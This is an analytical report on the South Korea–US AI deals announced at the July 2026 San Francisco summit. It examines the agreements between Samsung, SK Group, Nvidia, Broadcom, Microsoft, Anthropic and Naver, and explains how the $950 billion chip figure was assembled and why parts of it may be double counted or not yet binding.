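# The $950 billion South Korea–US AI deals of July 2026: who signed, what they cover and how much is binding

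## The San Francisco summit, the companies and the terms used

On 24 July 2026, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung hosted an artificial intelligence summit in San Francisco, where Korean companies and mostly American technology companies announced deals in memory chips, chip manufacturing, data centers, robotics and AI services. The Korean presidential office valued the chip deals at $950 billion (about 1,375 trillion won) over five years, with about $750 billion for SK Group and $200 billion for Samsung Electronics. The office said the total represents chips that foreign customers would buy from Korean makers, not investment.

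### The day at The Midway

Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT ran the summit at The Midway, an event venue in San Francisco's Dogpatch neighborhood. More than 230 people attended, according to *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the presidential office's website. They included executives, researchers, startup founders, investors and students.

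Lee shared the stage with the heads of four American companies: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Hock Tan of Broadcom, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Lee had met each of them separately before the session. Four Korean business leaders joined them: SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won, Samsung Electronics executive chairman Lee Jae-yong, Naver founder Lee Hae-jin and Hyundai Motor Group head Chung Euisun. Satya Nadella of Microsoft took part by video.

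Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, announced the $950 billion at a press briefing afterwards. *국내 기업·글로벌 빅테크, 9500억달러 AI 반도체 협력 추진한다* (유, 2026) dates the briefing to 24 July local time. Seoul is 16 hours ahead, so other Korean reports put the same events on 25 July. Kim worded the announcement carefully, saying the companies "have agreed to pursue" this cooperation, as quoted in The Korea Herald's *San Francisco visit turns Lee’s three flagship megaprojects into global investment*. Kim also presented the deals as foreign backing for the three megaprojects that Lee's government had announced in June. These are plans for chip plants, AI data centers and physical AI (AI that controls machines such as robots and cars).

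In his speech, *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, Lee (2026) made four pledges on Korea's behalf. Korea would become an "irreplaceable pillar" of the global AI supply chain, with chip plants both around Seoul and in the provinces so that production could continue through a crisis. It would put AI to use faster than any other country and, toward the end of 2026, launch an "AI for All" project for all 50 million citizens. It would help other countries develop AI tools suited to their own languages and industries. Finally, it would develop AI responsibly and spread the gains through what Lee called an "AI Universal Basic Society". The speech puts no dollar value on the company deals. Lee called them "a major AI investment initiative", which describes the data center plans better than the chip sum.

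### What the companies make and what they need

On the eve of the summit, Ramage guessed in *What the San Francisco AI Summit Means for U.S.-Korea Tech Cooperation* that the American executives would come for better access to Korean memory chips, and pointed out that Korea's planned data centers needed American processors. Most of what followed fit that description.

An AI accelerator is a specialized processor for AI work, either a graphics processing unit (GPU) such as those Nvidia sells or a custom chip such as those Broadcom designs. It can work only as fast as memory feeds it data. Computers and servers normally use dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) as their working memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the accelerator and supplies it with data much faster than ordinary DRAM. Huang told the summit that Nvidia could not have invented the supercomputers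 behind today's AI if Koreans had not invented HBM, according to NVIDIA's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future*.

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, SK Group's chip company, make both kinds of memory. Samsung also runs a foundry, a business that manufactures chips designed by other companies, and offers advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory chips closely in one unit. It could therefore in principle manufacture a customer's processor, supply the memory and put the two together. Samsung wants customers for all of these services, and Yang's Reuters report, *Samsung Elec wins $200 billion Broadcom AI chip partnership, boosting foundry push*, treated the Broadcom deal as a gain for the foundry in particular. SK hynix has no comparable offer in processors. It wants buyers who commit to large volumes years ahead, so that it can plan production.

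On the American side, Nvidia needs HBM for the GPUs it sells to data centers. Broadcom designs accelerators to order for large cloud companies, according to Nam and Lee (2026) in *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms*. It has no plants to make these chips, so it needs a manufacturer as well as memory. Microsoft, which runs the Azure cloud service, wants memory for its servers. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops the models behind ChatGPT, need enormous computing power to train and run their models. Chey said OpenAI had urged SK to supply it with chips directly, according to *Samsung Elec, SK Group seal $950b deals*, a Reuters report carried by DealStreetAsia.

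The Korean companies are customers too. SK Telecom, the group's mobile carrier, and Naver, which runs Korea's leading search engine, both plan large data centers of the kind Nvidia calls AI factories. They need Nvidia's GPUs and partners to share the cost. Some of the trade is therefore circular. SK hynix sells HBM to Nvidia, which builds it into its Vera Rubin computing systems, and SK Telecom installs those systems in Korea.

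People in the industry measure such data centers by the electricity they can draw. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. Korean officials equated the roughly 5 GW of data centers in the summit's plans with about 2 million of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, according to *한미 빅테크 1천400조원 AI 동맹…반도체·AI공급망 구축 본격화* (한, 2026). Nvidia put Naver's planned 0.2 GW at about 100,000 GPUs of a newer type. These estimates imply roughly 400,000 to 500,000 GPUs per gigawatt.

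Three more companies have smaller or different parts:

- Samsung SDS, the IT services company of Samsung Group, helps businesses adopt AI. It wants a strong model to offer them, and Anthropic wants a partner that already knows Korean corporate customers.
- Hyundai Motor Group makes cars and robots, and looks to American companies for the software and processors that would let them act on their own.
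- Brookfield brings money. It is an investment firm with more than $1 trillion under management, and it is Canadian, which is one reason to call the foreign partners "mostly American".

### Why memory was scarce

The summit took place during a memory chip shortage that favored sellers. The market research firm IDC (2026) attributed the shortage mainly to AI data centers, whose demand for HBM and server DRAM was growing faster than manufacturers were adding capacity. It said the large producers were also contributing by deliberately holding back volume and putting profit first.

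HBM and ordinary DRAM also compete for the same production capacity, so a shortage of one becomes a shortage of both. Analysts at the research firm TrendForce argued, in a forecast covered in Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*, that a maker that dislikes the price a customer offers for HBM can produce more DRAM instead. TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise by 58 to 63 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*. It forecast a further rise of 13 to 18 percent for the third quarter, when the summit took place. Together, the forecasts imply a rise of roughly 80 to 90 percent in half a year.

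High memory prices normally lead to new supply, but only after a long delay. Deloitte said that building a memory plant and bringing it to full production often takes three to five years, and it did not expect higher spending on plants to affect supply or prices much in the next year or two. Buyers worried about supply in 2028 therefore have good reason to approach manufacturers in 2026.

Buyers of HBM have few manufacturers to choose from. SK hynix held 50 percent of the market and Samsung 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research estimate reported by SamMobile (2026). The two companies' combined share of the whole DRAM market was smaller. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* put Samsung at 38 percent and SK hynix at 25 percent for the same quarter, compared with 24 percent for Micron of the United States and 10 percent for CXMT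 of China, which had 4 percent a year earlier.

Chey told the audience that Huang asks for more chips every time they have dinner, and predicted that whatever number Huang had given that day would be too low. Chey sells memory, so this is partly salesmanship, but independent forecasts pointed the same way. In another survey, TrendForce had already forecast a shortage of server DRAM in 2027.

### The six agreements

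Three kinds of document recur in these deals. A letter of intent (LOI) is a signed statement that the parties mean to reach a deal. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed outline of planned cooperation. Neither is usually enforceable on its main terms. In the memory business, a long-term agreement (LTA) is a supply contract that runs for several years instead of a quarter. Five days after the summit, SK hynix (2026) announced that it had LTAs with around 10 key customers. TrendForce, citing Reuters, noted that some of the company's long-term deals include deposits from the buyer.

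*샌프란시스코서 글로벌 AI 투자 이니셔티브…9500억 달러 반도체 협력* (서, 2026) gives the Ministry of Science and ICT's list of six agreements between Korean and foreign companies, with the parties and subject of each. The table combines that list with the type of document that the companies or the press named for each agreement.

| Parties | Subject | Stated value | Type of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics and Broadcom | Memory supply and foundry work, 2026 to 2030 | $200 billion | MOU |
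| Samsung SDS and Anthropic | Joint search for new AI business in Korea; training of engineers to deploy Claude | None | Strategic partnership agreement |
| SK hynix, SK Telecom and Nvidia | Memory purchases; AI data centers of up to 2 GW | $500 billion | LOIs |
| SK hynix and Microsoft | Memory purchases | None | Reports differ |
| SK Telecom and Anthropic | Investment and cooperation in a gigawatt-scale data center project in Korea | None | MOU |
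| Naver and Nvidia | Expansion of Naver's AI factory | $10 billion, including Brookfield's share | Investment agreement with Nvidia; nonbinding term sheet with Brookfield |

Only the values in the first and third rows are large enough to matter to the headline figure. They total $700 billion, so the other $250 billion must come from elsewhere in SK's business.

Sources differ on two entries in the last column. The joint release by NVIDIA and SK Group (NVIDIA, 2026) called their documents letters of intent, while photo captions in the Korean press described an MOU. This difference matters little, since neither is usually enforceable. The difference over Microsoft matters more. Edaily reported that SK hynix had signed a mid- to long-term supply agreement with Microsoft, which would suggest a binding contract, but Nam and Lee reported only that the two companies had agreed to explore ways of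 supplying server memory.

The ministry lists only Naver and Nvidia for the $10 billion Naver deal, but up to $9 billion of it would come from Brookfield. Nvidia plans to invest $1 billion, on the condition that Naver first secures at least $9 billion of committed financing from others, according to a release from NVIDIA (2026).

Companies announced other plans the same day that are not on the list of six. SK Telecom and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, agreed to extend their partnership beyond the data center they are building in the southeastern Korean city of Ulsan. Hyundai Motor Group presented a robot development platform with Nvidia and a plan to build vehicles for Waymo, the American self-driving car company. Nvidia and KAIST, a Korean science and technology university, announced a joint laboratory for AI agents. Amodei said Anthropic had signed supply deals with Samsung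 Electronics and SK hynix, but gave no details. The next day, Korea's National Pension Service signed MOUs on investment cooperation with six Silicon Valley venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital.

OpenAI is not a party to any of the six agreements, although Altman was on the stage and several Korean news reports named OpenAI among the partners in the package. Altman and Chey met that day to discuss long-term cooperation in AI infrastructure and memory, according to *SK Forms 'AI Alliance' with NVIDIA, Microsoft, and Anthropic* (Kim, 2026). OpenAI's dealings with Samsung and SK began before the summit. A photograph in The Korea Times' *Korea’s AI alliances with global tech giants spotlighted* (2025) shows Altman and Lee Jae-yong at the signing of a letter of intent at Samsung's office in Seoul on 1 October 2025. SK is developing a data center with OpenAI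 in the southwest of the country, according to Digital Today.

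## What the $950 billion counts and what it leaves out

The $950 billion is the sum of Samsung's $200 billion and SK's $750 billion, as 송 (2026) explained in *靑 "삼성·SK, 9500억달러 반도체 협력"...한미 'AI 혈맹' 구축*. 최 (2026), in *SK 7500억불·삼성 2000억불…빅테크와 9500억불 반도체 잭팟*, gave the amounts in won as 290 trillion for Samsung and 1,085 trillion for SK, which add up to the official 1,375 trillion.

The two chip arrangements already use up the whole sum, so everything else that Kim Yong-beom announced at the briefing must lie outside it.

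| Item in Kim's briefing | Stated value | Inside the $950 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics and Broadcom: memory and foundry work | $200 billion | Yes |
| SK Group with Nvidia and others: memory | $750 billion | Yes |
| AI data centers of about 5 GW | No dollar total | No |
| Naver's AI factory | $10 billion | No |
| Hyundai's plans with Nvidia and Waymo | None | No |
| Samsung SDS and Anthropic | None | No |
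| Ministry of Science and ICT and AMD | None | No |

The last row is an MOU that the ministry signed with the American chip designer AMD on 23 July, the day before the summit. The two will build and test computing systems that combine AMD's processors with AI chips designed in Korea. Kim mentioned it along with the chip deals, but it has no price and adds nothing to the total.

The presidential office's own article also separates the $950 billion from the data centers. In it, Nguyen applied the figure to a "semiconductor partnership" and named data centers and physical AI as further areas of cooperation. TrendForce's *South Korea Announces US$950 Billion AI Semiconductor Cooperation* (2026) likewise treats the 5 GW of data centers as separate.

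### How exact the sum is

Both parts of the $950 billion are round numbers. In its release, carried in StorageNewsletter's *Samsung Electronics and Broadcom Expand Strategic Collaboration Across Memory and Foundry Technologies*, Samsung values the Broadcom deal at "more than $200 billion" through 2030. The Reuters report in DealStreetAsia gives "up to $200 billion", a maximum rather than a minimum. Samsung's own wording deserves more weight, and Yang's report, also for Reuters, matches it. The release gives a single figure for memory and foundry work together, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $200 billion is for memory.

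"Five years" is also approximate. The Samsung deal runs through 2030, which is less than four and a half years after the summit, or five years if the companies count all of 2026. Over five years, the headline figure averages $190 billion a year, and SK accounts for $150 billion of that.

Conversions into won vary because writers used different exchange rates. The official figure of 1,375 trillion won implies about 1,447 won to the dollar. *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026), a Yonhap news agency report in The Korea Times, converts the cost of the three megaprojects at about 1,465 won, which would make $950 billion about 1,392 trillion won. One Korean headline rounded the sum up to 1,400 trillion won. The difference between 1,375 and 1,392 trillion won, nearly $12 billion, is larger than the Naver deal but comes only from the exchange rates.

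### Conflicting versions in the press

Many reports did not clearly separate the chip deals from the rest. Yonhap described "a series of cooperation projects" worth a combined $950 billion, and Reuters gave the same figure for "new AI initiatives". A reader of either could easily assume that the total included the data centers and robots. MLex's *South Korea unveils nearly $1tr in AI initiatives at San Francisco event* (2026) describes the package as "mostly" memory purchases, which also suggests the total could include other things.

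券商中国's *周末突发，芯片巨头集体宣布，6万亿计划曝光* (2026), from a Chinese financial outlet, cites Yonhap as reporting that the projects represent a total investment of $950 billion. Yonhap's English report doesn't use that phrase and gives only what the projects are worth, so the word "investment" may have been introduced in translation. Kim said the opposite at the briefing, describing the chip deals as advance orders. The Chinese article is also inconsistent, since it opens by calling the same $950 billion a chip partnership.

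The presidential office counted SK's partnership with Nvidia, worth more than $500 billion, as part of SK's $750 billion, according to the Reuters report. Yi (2026), in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*, and TrendForce did the same. 叶, in *韩国绑定美国AI产业链！三星、SK海力士与英伟达、博通等签9500亿美元芯片大单*, described all $950 billion as memory supply and mistakenly presented the SK and Nvidia plan as a further announcement. Adding the two would overstate the package at more than $1.45 trillion.

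Nvidia accounts for only part of the $750 billion. In giving the figure, Kim referred to Nvidia and other global technology companies, though Nvidia was the only buyer of SK's memory that Kim named. Nvidia's own announcement gives a figure of "$500-billion-plus".

### What is inside the SK–Nvidia figure

Kim described all of SK's $750 billion as long-term supply of advanced memory, but the largest part also covers data centers. According to the joint release by NVIDIA and SK Group, their partnership, worth more than $500 billion, "spans from AI factory construction to AI memory supply". It includes SK Telecom's plan for data centers of up to 2 GW as well as SK hynix's memory sales.

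Kim listed SK Telecom's data centers under the 5 GW, which is not part of the $950 billion, but they also belong to the Nvidia partnership, which is counted in it. TrendForce's summary includes both statements and does not reconcile them.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told an interviewer that the figure of over $500 billion for Nvidia and SK Group includes the money Nvidia will spend on memory chips and the money SK will spend on Nvidia's supercomputers, according to 财联社's *报道称英伟达与SK集团共同推出价值超过5000亿美元的AI计划* (2026), a Chinese wire report. 每日经济新闻's *英伟达与SK集团据悉推出价值超5000亿美元的AI计划* (2026) gives the same explanation. Both reports are secondhand, but they are consistent with what Huang told President Lee the same day, that the partnerships would represent "over $500 billion of business together". That phrase describes sales between two companies that buy from each other.

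Neither company published the split between AI factories and memory, which Converge Digest, a trade publication, noted was "not disclosed". The Korea Herald reported that Huang did not tell Lee at their meeting how the companies had calculated the figure or what period it covered. The joint release does not specify a period either. The five-year span comes from Kim, who applied it to SK's $750 billion as a whole.

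Some of this business was not new in July. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and SK Group enter $500 billion AI partnership* says the partnership includes a memory supply agreement that the companies unveiled in June, the 2 GW data center plan, and future expansions of AI infrastructure. The joint release describes the data center plan as "recently announced". 최 nevertheless called the whole $950 billion "new" supply cooperation.

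There are still reasons to think that memory makes up most of the Nvidia figure. When Chey Tae-won discussed the numbers at the summit, he referred to Nvidia's projected need for memory over the next five years and did not mention SK's own purchases. The Naver deal allows a rough estimate of those purchases. If Naver's $10 billion pays for the 0.2 GW that Nvidia described, a gigawatt costs about $50 billion, and SK Telecom's 2 GW would cost about $100 billion. Part of that would go to buildings and power equipment, which Nvidia does not sell. That would leave at least $400 billion of the partnership for memory, or about $80 billion a year. This memory estimate would be too high if the companies also counted large data centers beyond the first 2 GW.

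An estimate reported in November 2026 makes $80 billion a year between one buyer and one supplier easier to believe. In June, Huang had said only that Nvidia already bought "billions and billions of dollars each year" from SK hynix and that the amount would grow substantially, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia clinches deals with South Korean giants including SK Group* (2026). The November estimate, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, is that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose by almost $250 billion in a single quarter, mainly because of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. This shows Nvidia buying on the scale of the SK deal, but the estimate covers all of Nvidia's suppliers, so it cannot confirm SK's share.

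### Counting the same memory twice

The Vera Rubin systems that SK Telecom plans to buy from Nvidia will contain SK hynix's HBM4 memory. If the companies add up purchases in both directions, as Huang described, they count some of this memory twice.

With invented prices, if SK hynix sells Nvidia $10 of memory and Nvidia puts it into a machine that SK Telecom buys for $100, SK Group and Nvidia have done $110 of business. The memory is in that total twice, once as a sale by SK hynix and again as part of the machine's price. Korea's chip sales in this example are only $10, and SK Group has paid Nvidia $90 more than it received.

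The $110 is a fair measure of how much business two companies do with each other, but the Korean government includes it in a total that is supposed to show foreign demand for Korean chips. SK Telecom's $100 should not be in that total, because it is money leaving Korea for an American supplier.

SK's payments for the machines themselves are probably the larger part of the error and could plausibly come to tens of billions of dollars. The memory counted twice probably adds less, because Nvidia sells systems all over the world and only the memory in machines that SK buys back can enter the sum twice.

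### The other $250 billion

Somewhat less than $250 billion of SK's total lies outside the Nvidia partnership, because the Nvidia figure is "more than" $500 billion. What the remainder covers depends on how the presidential office handled SK's purchases from Nvidia.

The calculations here use D for the value of those purchases and treat the Nvidia figure as exactly $500 billion. If the office counted the whole partnership in the $750 billion, other customers account for $250 billion, and SK's memory sales total $750 billion minus D. If the office meant that all $750 billion is memory, Nvidia buys $500 billion minus D of it, and other customers must buy $250 billion plus D.

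If D is $100 billion, the top of the rough guess above, the first reading lowers SK's memory sales to $650 billion and the combined chip total for SK and Samsung to $850 billion. The second reading keeps the $950 billion unchanged but leaves $350 billion of memory for other customers to buy. The first looks more likely because Reuters reports that the presidential office included the Nvidia partnership in SK's total at its full value, with no sign that anyone subtracted the data centers first.

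Korean officials did not break down the rest by company. Microsoft is the most obvious candidate, since its agreement with SK hynix is the only other purchase of SK memory on the science ministry's list of six. MLex also lists Microsoft among the buyers in its summary of the official statements. The value of Microsoft's agreement has not been published, but if Microsoft accounted for all of the rest, it would be spending about $50 billion a year on SK's memory.

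More likely, several customers share it. SK Group's announcements that day covered Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to *SK그룹, 엔비디아와 5000억 달러 규모 AI 협력…글로벌 빅테크 동맹 확대* (임, 2026). Anthropic's agreement on the ministry's list is for a data center, though Dario Amodei also spoke of a supply deal with SK hynix. OpenAI has requested chips from SK, and Broadcom's Hock Tan said, according to Chey, that Broadcom's need for memory was likely to exceed the available supply, but neither is an order.

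Five days later, SK hynix said it had long-term agreements with around 10 key customers. Another possible explanation, then, is that the office added up contracts that SK hynix already had, or was already negotiating, with customers who took no part in the summit. If so, some of the $250 billion would have existed without the San Francisco meeting.

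## SK's $750 billion: memory chips for Nvidia, Microsoft and other buyers

Jensen Huang and Chey Tae-won presented a multi-year agreement between Nvidia and SK hynix in Seoul on 8 June 2026, more than six weeks before the San Francisco summit opened. The agreement combined a supply contract with joint chip development, and the July announcement built on both. The rest of the $750 billion would have to come from Microsoft and other customers, most of them unnamed.

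### The June agreement and what July added

박 (2026), in *엔비디아-SK, 2년 LTA 공식화…이젠 삼성전자 차례*, described the June deal as a two-year LTA (long-term agreement), but Huang said at the joint briefing that it would run for two years or more and could keep being extended. The companies announced no volume, price or total value.

赵 reports in *英伟达与海力士官宣多年合作计划，锁定先进存储供应* that Nvidia and SK hynix planned to develop memory for four Nvidia products: the Vera Rubin AI supercomputer, the Vera processor, the RTX Spark chip for personal computers and the Jetson Thor computer for robots. Vera is a general-purpose server processor, which Nvidia had not sold separately before. Techzine reported that Huang confirmed Vera uses DRAM from SK hynix. Nvidia therefore now needs ordinary server memory as well as HBM.

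Joint development is largely about timing. An AI accelerator takes years to design, and its designers must decide early how much memory will sit beside it and how fast that memory will run. The memory maker develops a matching stack, which must work in the same package as the processor and pass the customer's qualification tests before mass production can start. TrendForce cited this long process as a reason large customers now negotiate specifications and volumes for several product generations in advance. Huang said in June that Nvidia and SK hynix were designing their roadmaps together. This means SK hynix can learn what a future Nvidia system needs before it orders the equipment to make the memory, and Nvidia can design around memory it expects to get.

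Under the June deal, SK hynix will also use Nvidia's software. Its engineers will run chip design simulations on CUDA-X and PhysicsNeMo, and the company will use Omniverse to build virtual copies of its plants, known as digital twins, where it can test changes to production.

Huang had confirmed the week before that Samsung and Micron could also supply HBM4 for Vera Rubin, besides SK hynix, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia locks in SK Hynix for the AI memory race*. Analysts quoted there put SK hynix's share of that memory at 60 to 70 percent and Samsung's at 25 to 30 percent. The gap may have narrowed since. In October the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. That estimate covers all HBM customers, not only Nvidia, but a stronger Samsung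 gives Nvidia more room to bargain.

In July, Nvidia and SK Group called their new memory partnership "a follow-up measure" to the earlier technical one. Nvidia would get a stable supply of next-generation memory, and the two companies would continue to develop HBM together, so the new partnership added little on the technical side. It did add a value of more than $500 billion, which also covers SK Telecom's data center project, and a longer term. Kim Yong-beom spoke of five years, compared with the roughly two guaranteed by the June contract.

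Kim also called the deals a kind of long-term purchase contract, according to *삼성·SK, 빅테크와 1375조 반도체 동맹…'AI 3대 프로젝트' 가동(종합)* (송, 2026). That describes the June contract better than the letters of intent that followed it. It is unclear whether SK hynix and Nvidia have since turned their two-year contract into a five-year one.

### What SK hynix would supply

Besides HBM, SK hynix sells AI data centers large volumes of server DRAM and solid-state drives (SSDs). The server DRAM is mostly in the DDR5 format and increasingly in compact modules called SOCAMM that suit AI servers. SSDs store data on NAND flash, a type of memory that keeps its contents without power. The table shows the status of each in October 2026, when SK hynix reported its third-quarter results.

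| Product | Use | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | Memory beside accelerators, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin | In mass production; SK hynix expected it to outsell the older HBM3E in the fourth quarter |
| HBM4E | Successor to HBM4 | Samples with customers; mass production planned for 2027 |
| Server DRAM | Working memory for server processors | DDR5 shipments up more than 40 percent in one quarter |
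| SSDs for data centers | Storage of data and of AI models' intermediate results | Sales growing; newest NAND process due to pass half of SK hynix's Korean NAND capacity by year end |

SK hynix was also working on custom HBM with major customers, according to 董's (2026) account of the October earnings call, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. In *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*, 杨 (2026) mentioned a longer-term product, high-bandwidth flash, which SK hynix wants to offer as fast storage for AI servers.

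A change in HBM specifications in the fall showed that much of this business is still open to negotiation. According to press reports relayed by 董, Nvidia had lowered its speed target for HBM4 and would accept some stacks of 8 memory layers instead of 12. SK hynix told analysts that customers make such changes because HBM is scarce and they want to build more accelerators from what they can get. Twenty-four memory chips make two stacks of 12 or three stacks of 8, but each extra stack needs another base die (the control chip at the bottom) and more packaging work.

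SK hynix said it had already allowed for this in its production plans and did not expect to lose business. It also said each HBM4E chip holds more data, which would offset much of the loss from going down to 8 layers. Its revenue from Nvidia therefore depends on the number of memory chips and the price of the finished stacks, and Nvidia's accelerator sales are only a rough guide to either.

### Microsoft and the other customers

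Microsoft was already a large customer before the summit. Earlier in 2026 it chose SK hynix as the only supplier of HBM3E for its own AI accelerator, Maia 200, according to Neowin's *Microsoft signs an exclusive RAM supply deal with SK Hynix*. Each Maia 200 has six 36-gigabyte stacks, for a total of 216 gigabytes. Windows Central's *Microsoft has reportedly scored a massive memory deal with SK Hynix*, which probably concerns the same deal, reported that SK hynix's share price jumped 8.7 percent.

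In May, SK hynix's chief executive Kwak Noh-jung attended a private Microsoft gathering of about 100 executives and policymakers. TrendForce, summarizing Korean press reports, said Microsoft was already buying DRAM and NAND as well as HBM from SK hynix. It described the relationship as part of Microsoft's effort to depend less on Nvidia. Herald Business reported that SK hynix, whose key buyer is Nvidia, also wanted to broaden its customer base by adding cloud companies.

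The July agreement with Microsoft covers memory for AI servers, but neither company announced its value. The roughly $50 billion a year remaining after Nvidia's share would be about a sixth of SK hynix's total sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft's purchases are probably less than that.

By late October SK hynix had signed long-term supply agreements with 14 major customers, up from around 10 at the end of July. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, described all 14 as cloud service providers. 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*, wrote in Korean that the 14 include large cloud providers, so a chip company such as Nvidia could also be among them. Microsoft could be one of the 14 under either description, but SK hynix did not name the customers.

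### How long-term agreements work

Memory makers used to agree prices and volumes with customers for one or two quarters at a time. These short contracts suited a product that varied little between makers, and they let both sides react quickly to the market. They also exposed manufacturers to severe swings. Manufacturers built plants when prices were high, and prices collapsed when the new supply arrived all at once. Hsiao (2026) argued in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that long contracts were replacing this pattern, at least for now.

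An LTA may contain some or all of these terms:

- **Volume.** The customer commits to buy a certain quantity each year, or the supplier reserves part of its capacity. In the strictest version, known as take-or-pay, the customer pays for the agreed quantity even if it takes less.
- **Price.** The two sides can fix a price, tie it to a market index, or let it move with the market between a floor and a ceiling.
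- **Prepayment.** The customer pays a deposit, which the supplier can deduct from later bills. The contract may let the supplier keep it if the customer backs out.
- **Penalties.** Either side may owe compensation if it buys or delivers less than it promised.

The pricing term matters most for a figure like $750 billion. Suppose a customer commits to buy 100 million chips a year at the market price, but never below $8 or above $12 each. If the market price rises to $15, the customer pays $12 and saves $300 million a year. If it falls to $5, the customer pays $8 and the supplier receives $300 million a year more than it would at the market price. The contract could be worth anywhere from $800 million to $1.2 billion a year even though the volume is fixed, so adding up such contracts over five years requires assuming a price.

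Deposits make a promise more credible because the customer has money at stake before the first delivery, but they do not guarantee that the customer will keep it. TrendForce warned that customers could renegotiate volumes, prices and delivery schedules if spending on AI falls short of expectations. A supplier that wants to sell the same customer its next generation of chips may prefer a compromise to a lawsuit.

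SK hynix has disclosed the form of its contracts but few of the numbers. On 29 July, five days after the summit, it told analysts that its long-term agreements (LTAs) typically last five years and include deposits and commitments to buy long-term volumes, according to Kim (2026). Song and Choi (2026) reported in *LTA Contracts Typically Last 5 Years* that the company had no single pricing model and was working out terms with each customer. SK hynix said then that it was hard to specify what share of its sales the contracts covered.

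In October SK hynix gave more detail, saying that the contracts now covered more than 50 percent of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices would follow the market within a range agreed with each customer, roughly as in the example above, but SK hynix did not publish the floors and ceilings. 권 also quoted the company as saying that deposits would help turn customers' purchase plans into actual orders. It did not disclose the deposit amounts or give details of penalties. SK hynix was discussing extensions beyond five years with some customers.

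On the October call, SK hynix said its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. That claim covers both signed contracts and demand that customers were still discussing. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*, separates the two and reports that SK hynix plans to keep a similar share of capacity under long-term agreements in the medium to long term and use the rest flexibly as the market changes. Under that plan, close to half of its output has probable buyers but no long-term contract.

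SK hynix said talks on the remaining demand were likely to end in orders because they were based on specific purchase plans. It also said customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply. Those requests are good evidence of a shortage, but they don't reliably measure its size, because buyers who expect to receive only part of what they ask for have a reason to ask for too much and may place the same request with Samsung and Micron.

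SK hynix also still seems to negotiate HBM prices every year. In October it had just settled 2027 volumes and prices with its main customers. If the multi-year contracts had already fixed HBM prices, it would have had little left to settle. The HBM part of the $750 billion therefore probably depends on prices for 2028 and later that nobody has agreed.

### How large $150 billion a year is

Spread evenly over five years, $750 billion is $150 billion a year, or 217 trillion won at the presidential office's exchange rate. SK hynix's revenue in 2025 was about 97 trillion won, based on a forecast in Fortune (2026) that sales would rise 265 percent to 355 trillion won in 2026. The plan looks implausible measured against 2025, because each year the company would have to sell the customers in this package more than twice what it sold to all its customers in 2025.

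Revenue then rose so fast that the comparison changed within months. SK hynix took in 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. The table's figures for the first two quarters are calculated from the nine-month total of 236.5 trillion won and the 32 percent growth between the second and third quarters.

| Period | Revenue (trillion won) | Yearly rate (trillion won) | 217 trillion won as a share of that rate |
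|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 97 | 97 | 223% |
| First quarter of 2026 | About 53 | 211 | 103% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 79 | 317 | 68% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 104.6 | 418 | 52% |

The share is slightly smaller in dollars because the won strengthened after the summit. At the rate Hsiao used in October, third-quarter revenue was about $79 billion, or $315 billion annualized, and $150 billion is 48 percent of that. If Nvidia buys at least $80 billion of memory a year, as estimated above, it would account for about a quarter of SK hynix's sales.

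This is close to the "more than 50 percent" of capacity that SK hynix has under contract for 2027 and 2028. The match makes it more plausible that the presidential office arrived at $750 billion by adding up LTAs, but doesn't prove it. At third-quarter prices and output, half of SK hynix's capacity would bring in about $315 billion over those two years, or two-fifths of the $750 billion. Some of that money may come from customers who weren't involved in the summit.

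Most of the growth came from higher prices. In the third quarter, SK hynix's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, rose by about 10 percent, while its average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high twenties. The price increase in the second quarter was similar, according to 董. Two consecutive increases of 28 percent would raise the price by 64 percent in total. At prices from the first quarter of 2026, $150 billion a year would buy about 78 percent of SK hynix's current output instead of 48 percent. At 2025's average prices, it would buy 2.2 times everything SK hynix made that year.

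### Doubling wafer capacity by 2030

SK hynix could reach $750 billion at lower prices if it made more chips. It plans to double its wafer capacity by 2030, according to 叶. A wafer is the silicon disc on which a plant makes many chips at once, and capacity is the number of wafers a plant can process per month. Doubling between 2026 and 2030 requires growth of about 19 percent a year.

The first increase in capacity comes from M15X, a plant in Cheongju that SK hynix expected to run at full capacity by the end of 2026, mainly to make more HBM4. The first of its plants in Yongin, south of Seoul, should follow in the first half of 2027. That plant alone could raise capacity by roughly 60 percent by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix’s record US IPO tests the AI trade’s hottest corner*. Another Cheongju plant, M17, is planned.

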